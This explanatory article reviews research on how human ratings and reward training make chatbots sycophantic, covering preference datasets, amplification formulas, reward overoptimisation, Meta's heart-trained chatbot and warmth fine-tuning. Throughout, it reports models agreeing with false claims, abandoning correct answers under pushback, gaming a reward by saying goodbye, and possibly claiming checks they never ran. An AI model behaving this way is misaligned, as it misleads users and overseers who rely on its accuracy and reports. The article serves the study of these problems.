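The models had only about seven billion parameters and were trained on the same kinds of task that the researchers used to test them, so the percentages don't carry over to current chatbots. But the evaluators had minutes to decide and money at stake, which a ChatGPT user tapping a thumbs-up usually doesn't have.

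The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study also had on screen everything they needed to find the errors. A chatbot that searches the web, edits files or books travel does things the user never sees, and the user rates its account of them. If it claims to have checked three sources but opened only one, a rater who sees only the answer can't tell, even with more time. The study didn't test hidden actions.

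### When agreement is the right answer

A preference for agreement is only worrying if the agreement is undeserved. Most studies can't separate deserved from undeserved agreement, because they record whether an answer sided with the user but not whether the user had a reasonable point. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (October 2026), checks this with an automated grader. The study also covers AI judges and personalisation, but the part on preference data is most relevant to ratings.

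The grader, a language model, first labels each claim in the user's message as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. Then it rates the answer on a seven-point scale, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). It flags inappropriate agreement only if the answer fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. "Exactly" scores 6 in both credit-card examples, but the grader flags it only as a reply to the false claim about the minimum payment.

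The grader also detects implicit agreement. In one example, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the chatbot answers that the science is "complex and still debated". The grader's guidelines count this as agreement because the evidence against the claim is overwhelming. Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 275. It also matched a panel of experts on 92.9% of 99 further examples.

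Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to three collections of human choices. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers were asked to choose as if they had written the requests themselves. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare answers from two models. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries, recruited to capture a range of values. For each pair of answers, the researchers checked whether the chosen one was more or less agreeable than the rejected one. The gap, in percentage points, is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

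| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties are the most common result in every dataset. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF result is close to the modest effect Sharma and colleagues had found in the same data. The new finding is that much of this preference concerns claims that deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, the preference is over four times as large for valid factual claims as for invalid moral ones.

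The claim that people simply prefer flattery is therefore too broad, but the Chatbot Arena data partly support it. Voters there favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims, where the user had misjudged a situation or another person. Their preference for the agreeable answer also grew with the potential harm of a mistake, from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes. In HH-RLHF, the same preference shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which fits the HH-RLHF results better than those from Chatbot Arena.

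The figures for single types of claim may be imprecise, because the researchers reported any group with more than 100 pairs. If the group behind the +23.4 was that small, the figure could be off by roughly 13 points either way. The true gap for Community Alignment, reported as −2.3, could easily be zero. The gaps also aren't adjusted for other differences between answers. Chatbot Arena's pairs usually come from two different models, so the more agreeable answer may also have been clearer or better informed. Three of the researchers helped create Community Alignment, the dataset that comes out best.

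Even deserved agreement can cause problems in training. If most users in a dataset are right, the answers that agree with them will usually be preferred, and a reward model may learn to favor agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it by training models on the preference data.

The raters in all three datasets compared answers side by side, and many were paid. None of the datasets consists of thumbs ratings from a deployed assistant. A ChatGPT user who taps a thumbs-up has chosen to react to a single answer, often in the middle of something that matters to them. The weak preference in Community Alignment is good evidence that a developer can collect ratings with little bias towards agreement, but we can infer little from it about the ratings OpenAI used in April 2025.

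### Rating answers to one's own prompts

Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to messages they typed themselves, which may explain why they rewarded agreement on invalid moral claims so much. Someone who asks whether they were right to cut off a friend has a stake in the answer that a hired annotator lacks. If people do reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts, annotators' choices understate the bias toward agreement in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because users of a deployed chatbot are nearly always rating answers to their own messages.

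The existing evidence is mixed. In the misconceptions experiment, crowdworkers were judging other people's mistakes and mostly chose corrections over flattery, as the conjecture would predict. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only had to imagine that the requests were theirs, and their gap on invalid moral claims was small. But the three datasets also differ in their raters, instructions and topics, any of which could explain the contrast.

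The experiments by Cheng and colleagues point the other way. Sycophancy raised quality ratings less when people discussed their own conflicts (0.46 points) than when they imagined being someone else (0.64 and 0.90 points). This comparison isn't a fair test either, because people's own conflicts were ambiguous and they discussed them over eight rounds, whereas the imagined disputes had a clear culprit and a single reply.

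In a direct test, people would write a message about a belief or dispute of their own, and researchers would pair each message with two answers of similar length and warmth, one agreeing and one disagreeing. Independent judges would decide beforehand whether the writer was right. The writer would then choose between the answers, and so would two strangers, one who shares the writer's view and one who doesn't. Writers might choose the agreeing answer simply because they believe it, so the key comparison is with strangers who share their view. If writers choose agreement more often than those strangers when the writer is wrong, then having written the message itself affects the choice. Detecting a difference between 60% and 55% would take about 1,500 choices per group.

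A cheaper version could use existing votes. Researchers could show new raters the Chatbot Arena pairs in which the user made an invalid moral claim, and ask which answer they prefer. If the gap fell well below 23 points, that would support the conjecture, though the new raters might also differ from Arena's visitors in other ways. If the gap stayed the same, the answers themselves would more likely explain it.

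## How training enlarges a small bias in the ratings

When two answers differed in how agreeable they were, the raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena picked the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. Training on this mild preference can make a chatbot agree with users almost always, even though a chatbot that only matched the raters' percentage would still correct people fairly often. It can also barely change the chatbot's behaviour. The outcome depends on how hard the developer trains the model and how the model behaved beforehand, and Shapira and colleagues worked out the conditions for each. Their formulas apply to any behaviour that an observer can identify in an answer, including compliments and long-windedness as well as agreement with a mistake.

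### Which answers become more common

The ideal trained policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a weight, exp(β × reward), and divides by Z, the average weight of the starting model's answers. An answer therefore becomes more common if its weight is above that average and rarer if it is below.

To apply this to sycophancy, take a prompt that contains a false claim, and let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with the claim and 0 for any other. The rate of agreement then changes by

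new rate − old rate = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than the rest. Z is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether training makes agreement more or less common.

The formula is easier to use with the answers split into two groups. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree, m₁ the average weight of those answers, and m₀ the average weight of the answers that correct the user. Then

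new rate − old rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

If every agreeing answer has the same reward, and so does every correcting answer, this reduces to a rule about odds:

new odds of agreement = old odds × exp(β × reward tilt)

The reward tilt is the average reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers agree with the user who thinks a minimum payment avoids credit-card interest, and raters prefer the answer that agrees 60% of the time. The tilt is then ln(60/40) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

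| Optimisation pressure β | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

At β = 5, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, as if five separate groups of raters had each reported the same 60:40 split, when only one group did.

A trained model matches the raters' 60% only by coincidence. A model that starts evenly divided reaches 60% at β = 1, but this one reaches 39%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) argues more generally that the result depends on the starting model's probabilities as well as the raters' preference, and that replacing KL with a related measure of distance doesn't remove this dependence.

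### Models that are sure of their answer

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model is evenly divided and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same kind of answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, hardly shifts. With the same raters and β = 5, a model that agrees with the false claim 1% of the time ends up agreeing 7% of the time. That is a rise of 6 percentage points, compared with 46 for the model that started at 30%, but it is still a sevenfold increase. At β = 10, the model ends up agreeing 37% of the time. Confidence therefore slows the growth of agreement, but prevents it only if the model never agrees with the claim to begin with.

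A model can also answer a question correctly and still abandon that answer when a user disputes it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to released ones, on multiple-choice questions. They measured how much more probable the model rated its own answer than the alternative, then objected to that answer. When the objection named another option, most of the models with post-training (any training after pre-training) gave up answers with a large probability lead nearly as often as those with a small one. The p in the formula is the rate at which the model agrees with the user's claim when that claim is already in the conversation. This rate may be high even for a fact that the model gets right when asked neutrally.

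### When a preference for agreement tilts the reward

For weak training, the two-group formula has a simple approximation:

change in the rate of agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward tilt

In the credit-card example at β = 1, this approximation gives a rise of 8.5 percentage points, close to the exact 9.1. Under weak pressure, sycophancy rises if the tilt is positive and falls if it is negative. Across many prompts, the direction depends on the average of p(1 − p) × tilt, so prompts where p is near one half get more weight than those where it is near 0 or 1.

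The reward tilt comes from comparisons in the preference data between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Comparisons between two agreeing answers don't show whether raters favour agreement. For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and data are unlimited, this average equals the reward tilt. The bias is towards whatever the user believes, so raters may favour agreement with users on both sides of a dispute, and a developer can't remove the bias by including equal numbers from each side.

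The average tilt can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided results. For example, nine in ten agreeing answers might be mild and beat a correction in 60% of comparisons, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1%. Agreement would then win 54% of comparisons overall. But each mild answer would score 0.41 above a correction and the fawning one 4.6 below it, so the average tilt would be −0.09.

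That negative tilt offers little protection. Very weak training does make agreement rarer. But once β exceeds about 0.1, the increase in mild agreement, which raters like, outweighs the loss of fawning answers, which they hate. By β = 5, agreement has risen from 30% to 75%, almost as high as it would be without the fawning answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen because the effect of strong training depends on the highest-scoring answers in each group, which an average can hide. Strong training can also make agreement rarer when the average favors it, if a few corrections are exceptionally well liked.

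Real preferences also don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, since raters may prefer A to B and B to C, yet C to A. Shapira and colleagues show that the tilt keeps its sign if the bias in the data is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. If all the choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, their theorem guarantees that a 60:40 preference will produce a positive tilt only when the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. The tilt may still be positive when the error is larger, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

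### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N has no β and uses only the order of the scores. For each answer, let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. Selection changes the rate of agreement by N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)). As N grows, U^(N−1) shrinks for every answer except those near the top, where U is close to 1. Unlike the formula for training, this one is exact for the procedure it describes, apart from tied scores.

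In the credit-card example, if every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, the highest-scoring of four answers agrees 76% of the time. The result is the same whether the gap in reward is 0.41 or 0.0041. Scores normally overlap, which weakens the effect. If an agreeing answer outscores a correcting one 60% of the time, the highest-scoring of two answers agrees 34% of the time, compared with 51% without overlap.

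### What happens when a developer adds a user signal

When a developer combines several rewards, a tilt in one can offset a tilt in another. OpenAI wrote on 2 May 2025 that it suspected the changes in its April update had weakened the primary signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The odds rule shows how this could happen, because when a developer adds weighted rewards together, their tilts add in the same proportions.

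Suppose a primary reward favours correction by 0.5 (a tilt of −0.5) and β = 2. Training on this reward alone reduces agreement from 30% to 14%. The developer then adds a reward based on users' ratings, which favours agreement by 2.0, and changes nothing else.

| Weight of the user signal | Combined tilt | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 14% |
| 0.1 | −0.3 | 19% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 30% |
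| 0.5 | +0.5 | 54% |

At a weight of 0.1, the new model is more sycophantic than the one it replaces but less so than the model before reinforcement learning. A developer who compared it only with that earlier model would see an improvement. At 0.25 the two rewards cancel out, so training no longer reduces sycophancy, even though the primary reward is unchanged. Harder training has opposite effects on either side of this weight. Raising β from 2 to 5 lowers agreement from 19% to 9% at a weight of 0.1, but raises it from 54% to 84% at a weight of 0.5.

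If the developer reduces the weight of the old signal so that the two weights add up to one, the user signal outweighs the old one at a lower weight. The two signals cancel out when the user signal has a weight of 0.2, and at 0.25 agreement has already risen to 35%.

The assumed tilt of 2.0 is strong. In a reward fitted to paired choices, it would mean raters preferred agreement 88:12, far more than the studies of preference data have found. With a 60:40 preference, the user signal would need a weight of more than 1.2 to cancel the primary reward. OpenAI has published neither the weights nor the tilts of its signals, so nobody outside the company can say which case is closer to the April update.

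### How the predictions fared in tests

Shapira and colleagues checked how often public reward models have a positive tilt. They used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests, in versions where the user tentatively suggests an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenges the model's previous answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user's view and 64 after being told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128.

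On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. This happened slightly more often with challenges than with suggestions, and the largest reward model did no better than the smallest. On most prompts the rewards favoured correction, so the theory predicts that training reduces sycophancy there. A developer who looked only at the average over all prompts could miss the large minority on which sycophancy should increase.

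The researchers next divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model, which had received no special instructions. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive tilt and less so on those with a negative tilt. This result follows partly from the theorem, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. The test still shows that a tilt measured on answers one model gave under special instructions can predict the direction of change in another model's ordinary answers.

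There is less evidence about training itself. A public model that had gone through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it came from, as the theory predicts. But Shapira and colleagues didn't train it using the rewards they had measured, so the comparison can't show that the tilts in those rewards caused the difference. They left tests of their proposed remedy, a penalty on agreement, for later work.

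The way the researchers produced the answers may also have distorted the measured bias. A model told to support the user probably writes in a more encouraging tone, and that tone may raise reward models' scores more than the agreement does. The researchers acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts are also poor tests of sycophancy. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. In another template, the user suggests the correct answer. If those prompts counted towards the total, part of the measured bias was a preference for correct answers.

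The theory assumes a reward model trained on unlimited data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum, and real training meets neither condition. Commercial reward models are also often much larger than the three in the test and learn from different data. The theorems explain how a tilt changes behaviour, but the figure of 30 to 40% may not hold for a particular commercial chatbot.

### How sycophantic models are beforehand

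The formulas take the starting model as given, but that model may already be sycophantic before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three open model families whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The table compares sycophancy rates just before and just after preference training.

| Sycophantic behaviour | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
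|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protecting the user's self-image in advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In every comparison, the supervised fine-tuned model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that pre-training and fine-tuning are the main sources of sycophancy and that developers' choice of training data may matter more than human preferences.

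These results are strong evidence against blaming preference training in general for sycophancy. They are consistent with the amplification theorems, which allow for both increases and decreases, but they don't confirm the theorems because Yang and colleagues did not measure the reward tilt. Some of the scores were already too high to rise much. For a model that sides with the user 92% of the time, p(1 − p) is only 0.07, so even a clear tilt would move the score by only a few points. The developers of these models also didn't train them on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live chatbot, so the study doesn't show what those ratings would add.

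OLMo 3 is the only model that became more sycophantic on all three tests, and another group found the same training stage responsible. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B emerges when the model trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of the increase, while six methods that also used the rejected answers all produced at least as much sycophancy as the original training. The model evidently learned something from the contrast between the two answers that it did not learn from the chosen answers alone, which fits a mechanism based on differences in reward.

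Yao and colleagues suggest that the disagreement over origins comes partly from treating different behaviours as the same. In their experiments, every base model already favoured an answer suggested in the prompt, and did so more strongly if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Yet base models largely kept their answers when the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", whereas every post-trained version gave way more often than its base model. Yang and colleagues found that base models gave way in 59 to 78% of cases, but the objections in their tests escalated from simple disagreement to arguments and citations. The results may well differ because base models yield to arguments but ignore doubt expressed without one.

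### Overoptimisation and Goodhart's law

Training can also go wrong when the raters have no bias. Goodhart's law is the adage that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It applies to reward models because a chatbot trained hard against one learns to exploit its errors, a problem called overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters and treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the large model. They then optimised a chatbot against a proxy and tracked the gold reward.

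The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy (Gao and colleagues write b as β, but their β is not a measure of optimisation pressure). Under best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), halfway to the distance at which it falls to zero. Under reinforcement learning, the gain peaks 37% of the way to the distance at which it falls to zero. The researchers fitted the best-of-N curve to data for N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

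Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any that the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Like stopping the training early, the KL penalty limited the damage but did not improve the gold reward at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

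*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far a developer can train on a given amount of preference data. In their model, the achievable gain grows with the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the predicted dependence on M well. Extra data therefore bring quickly diminishing returns, and a developer short of data would need roughly M⁴ comparisons to double the gain.

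Harder training worsens both overoptimisation and sycophancy, but the flaw in the reward differs. The proxy reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments departs from what the raters prefer, while the reward in the theorems exactly reproduces a rater preference that is itself biased. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their experiments leave out is this second problem, a mismatch between people's labels and what they really want.

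More data helps with only one of these faults. Ten million more choices from raters who prefer agreement 60:40 would give a very precise estimate of the tilt, 0.41, but the model trained at β = 10 would still agree with the false claim 96% of the time.

Collecting fresh ratings has a similar limitation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that retraining the reward model over several rounds reduces overoptimisation, but that the improvement levels off after about three. If the raters are biased, each round of ratings will contain the same bias. If each round also starts from the model the previous one produced, the effects multiply. In the credit-card example, two rounds at β = 5 raise the figure from 30% to 76% and then to 96%. Starting each round from the original model avoids this build-up, and it was the most robust approach in the simulations.

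A developer can distinguish the two faults by asking the same kind of raters to judge the trained model. If the reward rose but the new ratings fell, the training has overoptimised. If both rose while independent fact-checkers find that the model endorses more false claims, the ratings themselves are biased. OpenAI's April update looks more like the second case, since users in the A/B test preferred the version that turned out to flatter them.

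## What training on user reactions does to a chatbot's personality

Meta has published figures on how training on user reactions affected Meta AI, but OpenAI has never published the size of any effect that thumbs ratings had on ChatGPT. Han and colleagues built a reward from the hearts that users gave Meta AI, trained three versions of the chatbot that gave this reward different weights, and randomly assigned users to the versions. Their July 2025 paper is the most detailed public account of what happens when a developer trains a widely used chatbot on its users' reactions.

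### Why Meta chose the heart

Meta AI's users can also give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Han and colleagues compared how well each of the three reactions predicted whether new users stayed, which they defined as being active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. They adjusted for factors including the number of prompts sent and images requested on the first day. Users whose first-day rate of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds.

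These effects are small for such a large difference in ratings. Odds that are 8% higher turn a 50% chance of staying into a 52% chance. A rise of 10 percentage points is a hundred times the usual rate of hearts. The most successful version in the experiment raised the rate by 0.028 percentage points, which would increase the odds of staying by only about 0.02%, even if hearts caused people to stay.

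The regression can't show that earning more hearts makes users come back, because someone who enjoys the chatbot on the first day has a reason both to give hearts and to return. The paper also gives no retention figures for the three versions, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot that earns more hearts keeps more users.

### What the reward model learned

The reward model was trained on one million examples, 100,000 of which had a heart. Hearts were about a hundred times as common in this data as in real use, which gave the model enough of them to learn from. Its input was up to ten turns of the conversation, plus the latest prompt and the answer. On 5,000 later conversations, it ranked a hearted answer above one without a heart 85% of the time.

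It was also good at comparing whole chatbots. Han and colleagues had it score answers from ten earlier versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta saw when it tested those versions on users. But none of the ten had been trained directly on hearts, so the correlation doesn't rule out overoptimisation.

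The reward model predicted hearts, which is different from recognising good answers. It was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style. It also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because people rarely heart a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

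The researchers tested whether separate ratings can teach a model to compare answers. From each pair in a public Anthropic dataset, they kept one answer at random and labelled it as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the full pairs. This supports the method, but it doesn't show that heart reactions are reliable ratings, because each label still came from a person comparing two answers to the same message, which removes the effect of mood.

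### The three versions

Each version started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained on rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). The versions differed only in the weight given to the heart reward. Each reward had its own set of prompts, including ordinary user prompts for hearts and deliberately provocative ones for safety. Each version received at least a million prompts in the A/B test.

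| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A million messages from the baseline would get roughly 1,000 hearts, compared with 1,100 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval for the aggressive version's gain is 19% to 37%, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The moderate version's interval is just under 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, even though one enthusiastic user can give several hearts.

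The paper describes the drop in helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages mean little because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary, so the differences between scores are more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer a typical baseline answer to a typical aggressive one about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, they would prefer the baseline answer 52% of the time. These are predictions by a reward model trained on annotators' choices, and the researchers didn't ask people to judge the helpfulness of the three versions.

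The most visible change was in tone. A sentiment classifier rated the answers as more positive, and the researchers found them more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. When a user said thank you, the baseline model's reply was "No worries, take care!", while the heart-trained model's reply included a wish for "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Length hardly changed, which rules out the common problem of models earning reward by writing more.

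Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, a considerable change in how a chatbot holds a conversation. This happened even in the moderate version, where Han and colleagues saw no obvious reward hacking, meaning that the chatbot didn't seem to earn reward through a feature that correlates with good ratings but doesn't improve the answer.

### How the goodbye habit arose

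Users often gave a heart to close a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart as an average message. Many of those hearts were probably meant for the whole conversation and went to the farewell because it was the last message. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, so the chatbot could raise its score by saying goodbye, even though that did nothing to improve the conversation before it.

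When one user greeted the chatbot, the heart-trained model replied, "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye at every turn. When a user typed gibberish several times, it answered each message with good wishes and another farewell. The researchers found these farewells most often when the prompt was unclear or contained no real request.

The habit of saying "bye" grew more slowly than the simple theory of training would predict. Going from no heart reward to a weight of 0.1 multiplied the odds of a "bye" by about 2.8. If the rewards added up, tripling the weight to 0.3 should have multiplied the original odds by 2.8³, or about 22, and put a "bye" in 14% of messages, but only 2.8% of messages had one. The theory applies to training that reaches the exact optimum for one combined score, whereas Meta stopped after roughly 10,000 steps and trained each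 reward on different prompts.

Meta's chatbot became too quick to end conversations, while members of OpenAI's Model Behavior team had complained that the April update was too eager to prolong them. Training on users' reactions evidently has no single effect on personality. The effect depends largely on when people react and what the chatbot has just said, which a developer may not know before looking at the data. Han and colleagues noticed the connection between hearts and farewells in their training data, and it would have been hard to predict by assuming that a heart means satisfaction.

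Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where they were also most common in the training data. The chatbot's manner may not have changed most in these conversations, because people asking about tax may have received the same extra cheerfulness without reacting to it.

Meta's experiment is strong evidence that training on real users' clicks can make a chatbot more effusive. It provides no evidence about whether such training also makes a chatbot more sycophantic, because the published tests cover helpfulness, safety and refusals, but not factual accuracy or agreement with false claims.

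### Whether a warmer tone costs accuracy

In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish sycophancy from verbal tics, which they define as recurring expressions that have little to do with what the conversation needs. Counting phrases is enough to find a tic such as Meta's "bye", but finding sycophancy requires checking whether the facts justified what the model endorsed.

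The main evidence that a warmer tone can also make a chatbot less accurate and more sycophantic comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's 2026 *Nature* paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 conversations that people had shared with the public collection ShareGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 answers to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers, without using ratings or a reward. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

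Ibrahim and colleagues tested each model before and after warmth training on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. On plain questions, the original models gave wrong answers between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with the largest increases in medicine (8.6) and common misconceptions (8.4). The increases of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract must refer to particular models or kinds of message, since the average for plain questions is lower.

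The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. In the paper's opening example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and then says they are right.

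When the user stated a false belief, warm models made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals. On the same questions with no belief or emotion added, they made 6.8 points more. So roughly 4 of the 11 points come from agreeing with the user's false belief. The larger part looks like a general loss of accuracy, which is harder to explain as sycophancy because it also appears when the user has stated no belief.

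### Is warmth really the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the new text, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored 8.6 points lower on one test. Both refused harmful requests at similar rates. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

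The most important control used the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Three models trained on these did about as well as before, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. If fine-tuning on these conversations reduced accuracy regardless of tone, the cold models should have become less accurate too. Instructing a model to be warm also reduced accuracy, though the drop was smaller and less consistent.

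In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a control that the *Nature* study lacks by training models on the original answers with no change of tone. They used a larger set of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and three models of about 8 billion parameters each. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the three tests that both studies used.

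| Model | Test | Original answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | General knowledge | −2 | −6 |
| Llama 3.1 | Misconceptions | −9 | −9 |
| Llama 3.1 | Medicine | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen3 | General knowledge | −5 | −9 |
| Qwen3 | Misconceptions | −9 | −6 |
| Qwen3 | Medicine | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General knowledge | −14 | −5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Misconceptions | −3 | −2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Medicine | −10 | −9 |

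Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after fine-tuning on the original answers and 5.9 points after fine-tuning on the warm ones. In these models, the extra warmth did no measurable harm to accuracy beyond that of the fine-tuning itself. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to distribution shift, a mismatch between the casual, many-turn conversations used for training and the single factual questions used for testing. When they trained on 4,803 examples closer to the tests, all with warm answers, most of the loss disappeared.

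These results don't refute the earlier ones. The cold control in the *Nature* study used its three largest models, while Shi and colleagues tested only small ones, which may be easier to damage. Cold rewriting could also have improved the answers in a way that offset the harm of fine-tuning, which would make warmth look worse by comparison than it is. Nobody has yet published a comparison in which the larger models are trained on the unaltered answers.

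The same paper contains evidence against warmth from another test, MASK, which establishes what a model believes and then checks whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. After training on the closer-matched examples in a uniformly warm tone, all three models scored lower for honesty, falling from 50% to 27%, 31% to 22% and 68% to 55%. The models were also trained on a different set of answers to the same prompts, which were direct for mathematics, firm where users wanted agreement, professional for medicine and warm only for emotional support. All three scored higher with these answers than with the uniformly warm ones, at 42%, 51% and 62%. The test has only 125 questions, and tone may not explain the whole difference, because a firm answer to someone who is wrong also differs from a warm one in content.

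The paper's separate sycophancy test provides little evidence about warmth, because the models gave the sycophantic answer about 95% of the time before any fine-tuning and there was almost no room for an increase.

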